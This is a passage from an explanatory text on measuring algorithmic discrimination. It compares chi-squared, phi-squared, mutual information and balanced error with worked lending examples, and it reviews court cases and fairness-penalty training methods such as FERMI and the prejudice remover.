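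The smallest gap that counts as significant also depends on the number of cases. With two groups of equal size and an overall selection rate of 45%, that gap is about 14 percentage points for 200 applicants, 6 points for 1,000 and 0.6 points for 100,000.

Sweeney's data show the same effect. She reports separate counts for professionals she found through Google and people she found through PeekYou. She also reports results for Google.com, where she also counted ads with the word "criminal" as suggesting an arrest.

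| Instant Checkmate ads | Number of ads | Suggesting arrest, Black-identifying names | Suggesting arrest, white-identifying names | χ² | φ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com, all names | 1,126 | 60% | 48% | 14.32 | 0.013 |
| Reuters.com, professionals | 599 | 63% | 47% | 14.34 | 0.024 |
| Reuters.com, PeekYou names | 527 | 57% | 51% | 2.18 | 0.004 |
| Google.com, all names | 432 | 92% | 80% | 7.71 | 0.018 |

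The professionals' names have almost the same chi-squared as the full set of names but about half as many ads, so their phi-squared is nearly twice as high. Google.com has a much lower chi-squared than Reuters.com but a higher phi-squared. Chi-squared is higher on Reuters.com only because that site showed more ads, so a reader who compared the two sites by chi-squared would wrongly conclude that the problem was worse there.

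Žliobaitė warns that when we use statistical tests to measure discrimination, a significant difference may be too small to matter in practice. With 100,000 applicants, selection rates of 45% and 46% differ significantly, but many people would consider the gap minor.

A non-significant result also doesn't prove there is no discrimination, because the sample may be too small. For the PeekYou names, chi-squared is 2.18, below the 3.84 threshold, yet ads for Black-identifying names mentioned arrest six percentage points more often. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 2 points in the opposite direction to 15 points, so the data are consistent with parity and also with a larger gap than the one for all names together. If regulators accepted a non-significant result as proof of parity, a company could pass by auditing only a few decisions.

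Žliobaitė also writes that discrimination is present if the test rejects chance as an explanation, but rejecting chance does not establish discrimination. At the 5% level, the test would wrongly reject chance for about one in twenty lotteries. Even when the rejection is correct, something other than group membership may account for the gap. If the first lender had looked only at income, as in the example where income explained the whole ten-point difference, chi-squared would still have been 10.10.

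### Two or three standard deviations

American courts have used statistical significance as evidence of discrimination since the 1970s. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered how a Texas county chose people for grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people it had summoned over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if, in a large sample, the expected and observed numbers differed by more than "two or three standard deviations".

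Later that year the Court applied the same method to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood*. The school district had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. In the labour market including the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of teachers were Black, and the shortfall against that figure was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The choice of labour market therefore mattered far more than whether the threshold was two standard deviations or three, and the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide which market was the right comparison.

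For a two-by-two table, the square root of chi-squared is the gap in selection rates expressed in standard deviations. The 3.84 cut-off corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, and both lenders are at about 3.2, just past the courts' upper figure. This figure still depends on sample size. A lender with 100,000 applicants and the selection rates of Table A would be about 32 standard deviations from parity, slightly more than the Texas county's 29, even though the lender's gap is much smaller (50% against 40%, compared with the county's 79% against 39%).

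The courts wanted to know whether chance was a believable explanation for a disparity, and standard deviations help answer that. To judge the size of the disparity, a court has to look at the rates themselves or at a measure such as the impact ratio.

### Phi-squared as a measure of degree

Phi-squared can also be calculated directly from the selection rates p₁ and p₀:

φ² = (p₁ − p₀)² · (Pr[S = 1] · Pr[S = 0]) / (Pr[Ŷ = 1] · Pr[Ŷ = 0])

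Chi-squared divided by the sample size, or φ², meets the requirements for a measure of departure from statistical parity. It is zero exactly when the selection rates are equal, and it rises as the rates move apart if the group sizes and overall selection rate are held fixed. It is 0.0101 for Table A and 0.0104 for Table B. Its square root, φ, is the ordinary correlation between decision and group, which is about 0.10 for both lenders.

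The lenders' results are so close because the formula divides the squared gap by the product of the overall selection and refusal rates, and both the squared gap and this product are about six times as large in Table A as in Table B. Someone who cares about the number of people affected may prefer the mean difference, which leaves out this division.

Chi-squared and phi-squared rank two models in the same order when both are tested on the same applicants, because N is the same for both. In that setting, Kamishima's description of chi-squared as a measure is accurate. Chi-squared becomes misleading when people compare values from datasets of different sizes.

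Phi-squared ranges from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 only if everyone in one group gets the favourable decision and nobody in the other group does. Even if a lender with 40 loans for 1,000 applicants gave all 40 to group 1, phi-squared would be only 0.042. A low value is therefore not very reassuring when favourable decisions are scarce.

Small samples also inflate phi-squared. When decisions are independent of group, chi-squared still averages about 1, so phi-squared averages about 1/N. For 20 people that is 0.05, roughly five times the value for Table A. Dividing chi-squared by the number of cases gives a measure of degree, but an estimate from a small sample is still imprecise and needs a confidence interval.

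### The chi-squared divergence

The same idea works for any number of groups and any number of possible decisions. The *chi-squared divergence* replaces the counts in the chi-squared formula with probabilities:

D = Σ (Pr[Ŷ, S] − Pr[Ŷ] · Pr[S])² / (Pr[Ŷ] · Pr[S])

The sum covers every combination of decision and group. Each term compares the actual probability of a combination with the one that the product rule for independence would give, so D is zero exactly when statistical parity holds. For a recorded table it equals chi-squared divided by N, and for a two-by-two table it is phi-squared. Multiplying out the square gives a shorter version:

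D = Σ Pr[Ŷ, S]² / (Pr[Ŷ] · Pr[S]) − 1

For Table A the four terms are 0.278, 0.227, 0.178 and 0.327. They add up to 1.010, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.010.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues call this quantity "exponential Rényi mutual information" (ERMI) in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021), and note that it is the chi-squared divergence. They also adapt it to other criteria. To measure departures from equalized odds, they calculate it separately among people with the same actual outcome Y and then average the results.

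A single number for many groups is convenient, because differences and ratios of rates compare only two groups at a time. But it doesn't show which group is worse off. Every gap is squared, so the divergence is the same whether a lender favours group 1 or group 0 by the same amount.

### Training models with a chi-squared penalty

Developers can add the divergence to a model's prediction error during training as a fairness penalty. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, derived such a penalty from the Rényi maximum correlation, which is the highest correlation two variables can have after each is transformed in any way. Unlike ordinary correlation, it is zero only if the variables are independent. They penalised an upper bound on it, which made training practical and let them handle characteristics such as age or financial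 status without sorting people into bands.

Developers usually train large models on small random batches of data, which distort the estimate of the divergence. In a batch of one person, there is only one group and one decision, so the product rule holds exactly and the penalty is always zero. In a batch of 20 yes-or-no decisions, the penalty averages about 0.05 even if the model satisfies parity. Averaging over many batches doesn't cancel these errors.

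Lowy and colleagues solved this with algebra. For any number x and any positive number a, the fraction x²/a is the largest value that 2wx − w²a can take as w varies. Every term in the shorter formula for D is a fraction of this kind, and replacing each one with the matching expression removes the division by the share of people who receive each decision, which is what distorted the batch estimates. The sizes of the groups don't depend on the model, so the developer can calculate them once from the full dataset. The new formula is a plain average over people, which a random batch of any size can estimate without systematic error. Their algorithm, FERMI, alternates between adjusting the values of w to raise the expression and adjusting the model to lower it. They prove that it converges with batches of any size, but only to a point where small adjustments stop helping, which may not be the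 best possible model.

FERMI was tested on the Adult census data with batches of 1 to 64 people. With a batch size of one, none of the three rival methods did better than a crude baseline that replaces predictions at random with the most common answer. FERMI did almost as well with batches of four as with the full dataset. All the methods were judged by the largest gap in rates instead of by ERMI, so FERMI had no advantage from being graded on its own penalty.

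Baharlouei and Razaviyayn examined whether models trained this way stay fair when the population changes. They trained models on California census records to predict whether someone has a high income, then tested them on records from all 50 states. The sensitive groups were white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The criterion was equality of opportunity, which requires that people who actually have high incomes be equally likely to get that prediction whatever their group. They tuned every method to a violation of 0.02 on the training data.

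In the tests, Mary and colleagues' method had an average violation of 0.113 and an accuracy of 68.4%, while FERMI had an average violation of 0.051 and an accuracy of 70.2%. Both methods are designed to minimise the same divergence, so the gap probably comes from how they estimate it. Both violations were also well above the 0.02 in training, and the violation for Mary and colleagues' method was more than five times as high.

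Baharlouei and Razaviyayn's own method, Dr. FERMI, penalises the worst divergence that could arise if the population differed from the training data by up to a chosen margin, ε. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, one version of this penalty is equivalent to replacing φ² with (φ + ε)². The change matters most when φ is small. Near zero, φ² is almost flat, so removing the last traces of dependence barely lowers the ordinary penalty, while (φ + ε)² still slopes. The (φ + ε)² version had an average test violation of 0.039. Another version reached 0.035 with an accuracy of 69.7%, half a percentage point below FERMI's.

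Baharlouei's *F-FERM* extends the penalty approach from chi-squared to a wider family of divergences, and reports better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than competing methods at almost all batch sizes. Such comparisons depend partly on how unfairness is measured. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) compared a new penalty with the chi-squared one on crime data from US communities. The new penalty was no better when the researchers measured unfairness by a form of maximal correlation, but modestly better when they used mutual information.

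More recent work has proposed other penalties for the same criterion. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses distance covariance, which detects dependence that ordinary correlation misses. It mainly aims to prevent "fairness gerrymandering", where a model looks fair for each characteristic separately, such as sex and race, but not for combinations of them. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) argues that with existing penalties, small changes to a model's parameters can undo much of the fairness gained in training, and proposes a penalty based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence instead.

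A low penalty in training is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has been adjusted to do well on those records. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how much a model's violation can differ between the training data and new data, and checks them on the Adult data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records. The California experiment shows why a developer reporting phi-squared or any other measure should calculate it on people who were not in the training data.

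## How does mutual information measure the link between decisions and group?

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning an applicant's decision reduces uncertainty about the applicant's group. It is zero exactly when statistical parity holds, and the same formula works for any number of groups and possible decisions. Its value is nearly the same for the two lenders, about 0.0051 for Table A and 0.0054 for Table B. Researchers have used it as a training penalty since the early 2010s. The results have been mixed, partly because the usual penalty acts on a model's probabilities rather than its final decisions.

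### Entropy

*Entropy* is a number for how uncertain something is. For group membership, the formula is:

H(S) = − Σ Pr[S] ln Pr[S]

The sum covers every group, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in units called nats. Entropy is zero if everyone belongs to the same group and highest if all groups are equally likely. With two groups of equal size, it is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. This equals one bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss.

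Before learning the decision, someone guessing an applicant's group has 0.693 nats of uncertainty with either lender. Afterwards, the uncertainty depends on the decision.

| Decision | Share of applicants | Share of these in group 1 | Entropy of group (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, loan | 45% | 55.6% | 0.6870 |
| Table A, refusal | 55% | 45.5% | 0.6890 |
| Table B, loan | 4% | 75.0% | 0.5623 |
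| Table B, refusal | 96% | 49.0% | 0.6929 |

*Mutual information* is the entropy of the group minus the average entropy that remains once the decision is known. For Table A this is 0.69315 − 0.68809 = 0.0051 nats, and for Table B it is 0.69315 − 0.68771 = 0.0054 nats. A loan from the second lender strongly suggests that the borrower belongs to group 1, but few applicants get one, and a refusal gives almost no information about the group.

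These amounts are small. Learning all 1,000 of the first lender's decisions reveals about as much about the applicants' groups as being told which group seven of the applicants belong to. For the second lender, it is about as much as being told the group of eight applicants.

The same quantity can be written as a sum over the cells of the table:

I(Ŷ; S) = Σ Pr[Ŷ, S] · ln( Pr[Ŷ, S] / (Pr[Ŷ] · Pr[S]) )

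The four terms for Table A are 0.0263, −0.0238, −0.0236 and 0.0261. Like the chi-squared divergence, the formula compares the actual share in each cell with the share expected under independence. When the two shares are close, mutual information is roughly half of phi-squared, which is why the two lenders have such similar values on both measures.

### What the formula can and cannot detect

If decisions are independent of group, every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the sum. To see that nothing else gives zero, note that ln x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. Turning each ratio upside down and applying this rule gives:

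−I(Ŷ; S) ≤ Σ Pr[Ŷ] · Pr[S] − Σ Pr[Ŷ, S] ≤ 0

Mutual information therefore can't be negative, and a single cell that breaks the product rule makes it positive.

The formula uses only probabilities, so a third group or a third possible decision only adds terms. It also works for scores. In the earlier example, everyone in group 1 scores 0.5 and group 0 is split evenly between scores of 0 and 1. The difference in average scores is zero, but mutual information is 0.693 nats, its maximum for two equal groups, because each score occurs in only one group.

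Mutual information uses only probabilities, so it meets Han and colleagues' requirement that a measure ignore the scale of the scores. It would therefore also be 0.693 nats if everyone in group 1 scored 0.51 and everyone in group 0 scored 0.50, even if that gap made little practical difference.

Mutual information also doesn't show which group is worse off, so the analyst has to check the selection rates for that. If the lender in Table A had favoured group 0 by the same margin, the result would still be 0.0051. Unlike the impact ratio, mutual information is the same whether the analyst counts loans or refusals.

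### Three kinds of prejudice

In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) used mutual information as a training penalty. They defined "prejudice" as statistical dependence on the sensitive characteristic and distinguished three kinds.

*Direct prejudice* means that the model uses S, so two applicants with identical incomes and job histories can get different predictions because of their group. Deleting S from the model removes direct prejudice. *Indirect prejudice* means that Ŷ depends on S by any route, which is the same as violating statistical parity. *Latent prejudice* means that the other information X depends on S, even if that part of X has no influence on the decision. For example, a lender might hold applicants' first names, which usually reveal their sex, but never use them.

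Deleting S doesn't remove indirect prejudice, because other features can serve as proxies for it. In the Adult census records that the paper used, about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap grew to 34 points in the predictions of naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as unrelated among people with the same outcome. When sex was removed from the features, the gap in predictions was still 28 points.

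The paper's *prejudice index* is the mutual information between Ŷ and S. To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, Kamishima and colleagues divide it by the square root of the product of the two entropies:

normalized prejudice index = I(Ŷ; S) / √( H(Ŷ) · H(S) )

Dividing the mutual information between the decision Ŷ and group S by H(S) gives the share of the uncertainty about group that knowing the decision removes. Dividing it by H(Ŷ) instead gives the share of the uncertainty about the decision that knowing the group removes. Dividing it by √(H(S)H(Ŷ)) gives the geometric mean of these two shares.

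| Mutual information divided by | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (nats) | 0.0051 | 0.0054 |
| Entropy of group | 0.0073 | 0.0078 |
| Square root of the product | 0.0073 | 0.016 |
| Entropy of decision | 0.0074 | 0.032 |

Table B is 8% worse than Table A before normalization, about twice as bad on the normalized index, and more than four times as bad after division by the entropy of the decision. The second lender refuses nearly everyone, so its decisions have little uncertainty, and group accounts for a larger share of that uncertainty. A paper that reports "normalized mutual information" without stating the divisor omits important information.

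The normalized index reaches 1 only if the decision and the group determine each other. Even if a lender with 40 loans for 1,000 applicants gave all 40 to group 1, the index would be only 0.084.

### The prejudice remover

Kamishima and colleagues added their penalty to logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of a person's features. Training minimises a total of three terms:

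−L + η · R + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

The first term, −L, is the prediction error. L adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual outcomes, so −L is large when those probabilities are low. The last term adds up the squares of the model's weights, w, and discourages extreme weights that fit the training records too closely. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty.

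The middle term is the *prejudice remover*, and η sets its weight:

R = Σᵢ Σ_ŷ Pr[ŷ | xᵢ, sᵢ] · ln( Pr[ŷ | sᵢ] / Pr[ŷ] )

The outer sum runs over every person i, and the inner sum runs over both possible predictions. The first factor is the probability the model gives that prediction for that person. Inside the logarithm, the numerator is the average probability of that prediction in the person's group, and the denominator is the average for everyone. If the two groups have the same average, every logarithm is zero, so R is zero. R equals the number of people times the prejudice index. If a model's average probabilities for 1,000 people matched the selection rates in Table A, R would be about 5.1.

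An exact calculation would require averaging over every possible combination of features, which is hard, so the paper averages over actual people instead. An earlier version of the method represented each group by one imaginary person with the group's average features, which gave poor approximations.

The model has separate weights for each group, so it uses S. The paper calls this direct prejudice, and the model relies on it to remove indirect prejudice.

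### Results on the Adult data

The test used 16,281 records from the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive characteristic and income above $50,000 as the outcome to predict. The results are averages over five splits of the data.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalized index | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.052 | 0.189 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.049 | 0.184 |
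| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.042 | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.826 | 0.072 | 0.267 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.813 | 0.000004 | −0.002 |

The penalty reduced both measures of unfairness, with a growing loss of accuracy. An accuracy of 0.769 is barely better than predicting a low income for everybody, which would be right about 76% of the time.

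Calders and Verwer's rival method, two-naive-Bayes, fits a separate naive Bayes model to each group, then gradually adjusts the share of favourable outcomes in each model until the mean difference in the predictions is about zero. It was more accurate and far closer to parity than the prejudice remover at η = 15.

Kamishima and colleagues concede that their method, the prejudice remover, removes prejudice less efficiently than two-naive-Bayes, but argue that it distinguishes better between individuals. Two-naive-Bayes raises the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group, regardless of their ability to repay. The prejudice remover can rely more on features unrelated to group.

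The paper's evidence comes from an artificial dataset with two equally useful features, one of which also depends on group. With a heavy penalty, the weights on the two features were about 55 and −53 for one group and 56 and −54 for the other. The model seems to have corrected for group, which is a reasonable way to reach parity. As the paper describes the data, both features contain the same random number, so the opposite weights mostly cancel its effect, and a different constant for each group offsets what remains of the group difference. The paper instead takes the slightly smaller size of the second weight as a sign that the model tries to ignore the group-related feature, but a weight of −53 still gives that feature a large influence.

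### Why the two measures fell at different rates

Between η = 5 and η = 30, the mean difference fell by 93%, but the normalized index fell by only 60%. If the overall share of favourable predictions stays the same, mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the mean difference, so it should have fallen by more than 99%.

The paper doesn't explain this. One conjecture is that the share of people predicted to have high incomes collapsed.

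The published results at η = 30 would match a model that predicted a high income for 1% of men and for no women. About two-thirds of the records are men's, so the mean difference would be 0.010, the normalized index 0.017 and the accuracy about 77%. If the model did this, its impact ratio was zero even though the mean difference made it look almost fair.

Later results with the same penalty support the same conclusion. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) applied it with η = 30 to a slightly different extract of the Adult data. The model predicted high incomes for 5.0% of people, although 23.5% of the people in the data had them. Above η = 100, it put everyone in the same class.

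The mean difference fell from 0.172 with ordinary logistic regression to 0.056 with the penalty. If women account for a third of these records, the model predicted high incomes for about 7% of men and 1% of women with the penalty, compared with 24% and 7% without it. The impact ratio would then have fallen from about 0.29 to 0.18, so the penalty reduced the disparity in percentage points but increased it in relative terms.

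### Probabilities and final decisions

According to the 2017 paper, two-naive-Bayes did much better mainly because the prejudice remover makes the wrong thing independent of group. Its penalty uses the model's probabilities rather than the final predictions, which are favourable only if the probability is at least one half.

Suppose a model gives everyone in group 1 a probability of 0.6. In group 0, it gives half the people 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero. If people were selected at random with these probabilities, the selection rates would be equal. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model selects all of group 1 and only half of group 0.

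Kamishima and colleagues call independence of the probabilities *model-based independence* and independence of the final decisions *actual independence*. To show how much the two can differ, they use a small artificial model whose outcomes are independent of group by design. As they varied the share of favourable outcomes from 0 to 1, the final decisions were independent of group at only three points.

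The distinction may also explain the collapse in favourable predictions, though this too is conjecture. A model can lower the penalty by pulling everyone's probability towards the overall average, about 0.24 in the Adult data, which leaves few people with a probability of one half or more.

The paper calls a second problem model bias. Naive Bayes, for instance, assumes that features are unrelated among people with the same outcome. This is rarely true, so a prediction can be independent of group in the fitted model but still depend on group among real people. The prejudice remover avoids this problem by averaging over real records, which leaves the cut-off as its main weakness.

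The obvious remedy is to calculate the penalty from the final decisions. This makes training harder because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so the penalty's slope is usually zero and can't be used to adjust the weights. Kamishima and colleagues used a search method that doesn't need slopes. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and choosing a separate cut-off for each group.

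| Adult data, 2017 | Accuracy | Normalized index | Mean difference | Predicted high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.045 | 0.172 | 18.5% |
| Penalty on probabilities | 0.814 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 5.0% |
| Penalty on decisions | 0.828 | 0.00007 | 0.008 | 24.1% |
| Separate cut-offs | 0.840 | below 0.000001 | 0.000 | 16.9% |

On the Adult data, the new penalty was better than the old one in every respect. On Dutch census records, the old penalty reduced the mean difference only from 0.171 to 0.161. The new one cut it to 0.001 but lowered accuracy from 0.819 to 0.716. Separate cut-offs also reached 0.001, with a higher accuracy of 0.778. They are much simpler than either penalty, and they were also fairer than both on the Adult data.

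Accuracy in these tests means agreement with recorded outcomes, which may be unfair. The researchers therefore generated artificial records with two sets of outcomes, fair ones that were independent of group and unfair ones that were not, and trained models only on the unfair set. Ordinary logistic regression matched 98.4% of the unfair outcomes and 89.4% of the fair ones. With separate cut-offs, it matched 93.3% and 92.2%. A change that lowers accuracy on biased records can therefore raise it on fair ones, provided that fair outcomes really are independent of group, as they were by design in this test.

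### Continuous scores

Counting is enough to calculate mutual information for yes-or-no decisions, but it fails for a continuous score such as an insurance premium. If every customer pays a slightly different premium, each premium identifies one customer and therefore that customer's group, so a naive count gives the maximum mutual information even if the premiums are fair.

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, get around this by training a second model to predict a person's group from the score. Writing ρ for its predicted probability, n for the number of people and n_s for the number in group s, their estimate is:

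I(Ŷ; S) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ln( ρ(sᵢ | ŷᵢ) / (n_sᵢ / n) )

Each term compares the probability that the second model assigned to the person's true group with that group's share of the population. If the score doesn't help predict the group, the two are equal and the term is zero. In Table A, the best possible model would give a borrower a 55.6% chance of being in group 1, and averaging the terms over all 1,000 applicants would again give 0.0051.

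Steinberg and colleagues then divide the mutual information by the entropy of the group alone, so a value of 1 means that the score completely determines the group. This entropy doesn't depend on the model, so dividing by it never changes which of two models looks fairer on the same people. The normalized prejudice index can change that ranking, because it also divides by the entropy of the decisions.

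In a test on 1,000 simulated people, the normalized estimate was 0.271 when one group's scores were shifted relative to the other's. It was 0.082 when the groups differed only in the spread of their scores, although comparing average scores would have shown no systematic difference. In two cases where scores were independent of group, the estimates were −0.003 and −0.015. True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate can be if the second model predicts new people's group membership slightly worse than the group shares would.

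The main weakness is that a poor guesser makes the estimate too low. On new data, the estimate is on average no higher than the true mutual information, and the gap grows as the guesser gets worse. A low result can mean that the scores are fair or that the auditor chose a weak guesser, and Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to tell apart. A company auditing itself would have an incentive to choose a weak guesser.

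Using the estimate as a training penalty normally requires retraining the guesser at every step. In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) replaced the guesser with a least-squares model, whose best weights come from a single formula. In 100 simulated scenarios, the model's estimates were reasonable, though less accurate than those of slower methods. Training time grew in proportion to the number of people, compared with the square of that number for the competing penalties.

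The choice of guesser mattered here too. On crime records from 1,994 US communities, a guesser limited to straight-line relationships performed badly as a penalty, while one that allowed curved relationships was among the most efficient methods tested. On law students' grades, the straight-line version was mostly good enough.

### Several groups and several classes

The prejudice remover is still in use, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* lists it among five existing penalties. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) extend it to combinations of characteristics and to predictions with more than two possible values. They replace S with a list of characteristics, so that each combination forms its own group. They also replace Ŷ with whichever variable the chosen criterion requires to be independent of group, which for statistical parity is still Ŷ. Other criteria use conditional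 versions of mutual information.

On the Adult data, they combined sex, race and family relationship into eight groups, the smallest with 2% of the records. Without a penalty, the largest gaps in selection rates were between groups that differed in all three characteristics. With a penalty weight of about 0.16 or more, the selection rates of every pair of groups were within 20 percentage points of each other. This is a loose tolerance, which both lenders in Tables A and B would easily meet, but the gaps kept shrinking towards zero as the weight increased.

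For predictions with several classes, they trained an image model to classify celebrities' hair as blond, brown or black. They defined the groups by combining sex with whether the photograph was labelled "chubby". The strongest penalty cut mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

Monnier and colleagues estimate mutual information by counting within each training batch, so every batch needs enough people from every group. For the Adult data, they used the entire training set as one batch. Equality of opportunity, which uses only people with high incomes, gave weaker results, especially for non-white groups. Like the original prejudice remover, the penalty uses the model's probabilities, so a low penalty in training doesn't guarantee parity in the final decisions.

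The paper is inconsistent about whether values for different criteria can be compared. It reports 0.0037 for statistical parity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy, and concludes that the unpenalised model is less biased with respect to equal accuracy, but a footnote says that such raw values are not generally on a common scale. The footnote is right, because the two variables have different entropies. Another version, which Monnier and colleagues published through the research institute EURECOM, omits the comparison but keeps the footnote.

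### Small groups and rare decisions

Mutual information is an average over people, so a small group has little influence on it. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from a group that makes up 1% of applicants and approves 45% of the rest. Mutual information is then 0.0059, only slightly more than in Table A, where the disadvantaged group is half of applicants and has an impact ratio of 0.80.

This may help explain the results of the one comparison with another method in *MIFair*. The other method minimises the sum of each group's distance from the overall selection rate, so every group counts equally, whatever its size. With 20 groups and the strongest penalties in the comparison, MIFair had slightly lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), but its sum of distances was more than twice as large (0.191 against 0.081).

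MIFair was also much more accurate than the rival method, at 78.8% against 60.2%, but we can't conclude much from this gap about the rival in general. It was evidently not working properly in this test, since predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time and satisfy parity perfectly. The paper also reports mutual information of 0.32 for the rival alongside a sum of distances of 0.021. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because selection rates that close together can't produce mutual information that high.

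Rare decisions have the same problem as small groups. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) limits the mutual information between group and a representation, a processed version of people's data that someone else will use for a later task. In *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025), Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund replace the average with a limit that every possible value of the representation must meet. For each value, they use the chi-squared divergence to compare the mix of groups among people who have it with the mix in the whole population.

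In Table A, the divergence is 0.012 among people who got loans and 0.008 among those who didn't. In Table B, it is 0.25 among people who got loans, three-quarters of whom belong to group 1, and 0.0004 among those who didn't. Both lenders would meet a tolerance of 0.01 on mutual information, but only Table A's lender would meet a tolerance of 0.05 on the divergence for every decision.

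## How does balanced error turn fairness into a prediction task?

Balanced error measures how badly someone would do at guessing people's group from other information about them. If nobody can guess applicants' groups from a dataset, then decisions that use only that dataset can't differ much between groups. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses this idea to check for disparities without access to the decision system. For example, if an employer keeps its hiring software secret, an auditor who sees only the data the software uses, X, can try to predict each applicant's group, S, from it. The auditor must also trust that the software doesn't use S directly, since it could then treat the groups differently even if X couldn't be used to predict S.

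Someone can guess an applicant's group from the decision Ŷ or from the features X. The error of a guess from Ŷ measures how far a system is from statistical parity. The error of the best possible guess from X measures the furthest from parity that any system using those features could be.

### The balanced error rate

The *balanced error rate* is the average of the two groups' error rates. With Ŝ for the guess, the formula is:

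BER = ( Pr[Ŝ = 0 | S = 1] + Pr[Ŝ = 1 | S = 0] ) / 2

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide when one group is small. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to group 1. Someone who always guesses group 1 is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the applicants. Someone who guesses correctly for 80% of each group is less accurate overall but has learned something about them. The balanced error rate is 0.50 for the first guesser, no better than chance, and 0.20 for the second. When the groups are the same size, as in Tables A and B, the balanced error rate equals the ordinary error rate.

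Kamishima calls balanced error the "balanced error ratio", though it is an average. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds the two error rates without halving the sum, so random guessing gives a value of 1 in that paper.

### Guessing from the decision

Suppose someone guesses that everyone who got a loan belongs to group 1 and everyone else to group 0. For Table A, this guess is wrong for 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, so the balanced error is 0.45. For Table B, it is wrong for 94% of group 1 and 2% of group 0, which gives 0.48.

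In general, the guess is wrong about the members of group 1 who were refused, a share of 1 − p₁, and the members of group 0 who got loans, a share of p₀:

BER = (1 − p₁ + p₀) / 2 = 1/2 − (p₁ − p₀) / 2

Balanced error therefore equals one half minus half the mean difference, an identity that Menon and Williamson also prove. It is one half at parity. It gives the same information as the mean difference, so it also puts the lender in Table A further from parity than the one in Table B. One minus the balanced error is the chance that group 1's applicant wins the two-person contest described earlier.

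Balanced error has the same problem with direction as a signed difference. If the first lender reversed every decision, its balanced error would be 0.55. A lender that approved all of group 0 and nobody in group 1 would score 1, the highest possible value, although its decisions would reveal everyone's group.

Menon and Williamson's remedy is to score both a classifier and its opposite and take the lower score, which they call a *symmetrized* measure. A score of 0.55 becomes 0.45, and a score of 1 becomes 0. They point out that earlier work, including Feldman and colleagues' paper, implicitly assumed that decisions would predict group membership better than chance.

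### Guessing from all the features

The best guess from X assigns each combination of features to the group in which it is more common. In the version of Table A where the lender looks only at income, high earners make up 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, so the best guess puts high earners in group 1 and low earners in group 0. This guess is wrong for 40% of each group, so its balanced error is 0.40.

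The *total variation distance* between the groups adds up the gaps between their shares for every combination of features, then halves the sum:

d = ½ Σ | Pr[X = x | S = 1] − Pr[X = x | S = 0] |

For income, this is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. As del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) show in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, the distance determines the lowest possible balanced error:

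lowest BER = ½ (1 − d)

A decision rule that uses only X is also a guess at a person's group from X, so its balanced error can't be below the minimum, and its mean difference can't be above d. A lender that uses only income can therefore produce a gap of at most 20 percentage points, which it would reach by approving all high earners and no low earners. The lender in the example approved 70% of high earners and 20% of low earners, which produced a gap of 10 points. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) proves the same limit for decisions made from a processed version of people's data.

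The lowest balanced error achievable when predicting S from X measures how far X is from being independent of S. Independence of X and S is a stricter condition than statistical parity. It corresponds to the absence of what Kamishima and colleagues call latent prejudice, which is information about group membership in the data, whether or not the decisions reflect it.

An analyst can also guess a person's group from a model's score. Han and colleagues measure the area between two groups' score distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. Converting their results on the Adult dataset to balanced error shows that the fairness penalty raised the lowest balanced error for guessing sex from the score only from about 0.25 to 0.30.

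### Feldman and colleagues' theorem

Balanced error depends on the difference between selection rates, whereas the four-fifths rule depends on their ratio. Feldman and colleagues' theorem connects the two by including the disfavoured group's selection rate. Each line below is equivalent to the one before it:

p₀ ≤ 0.8 · p₁

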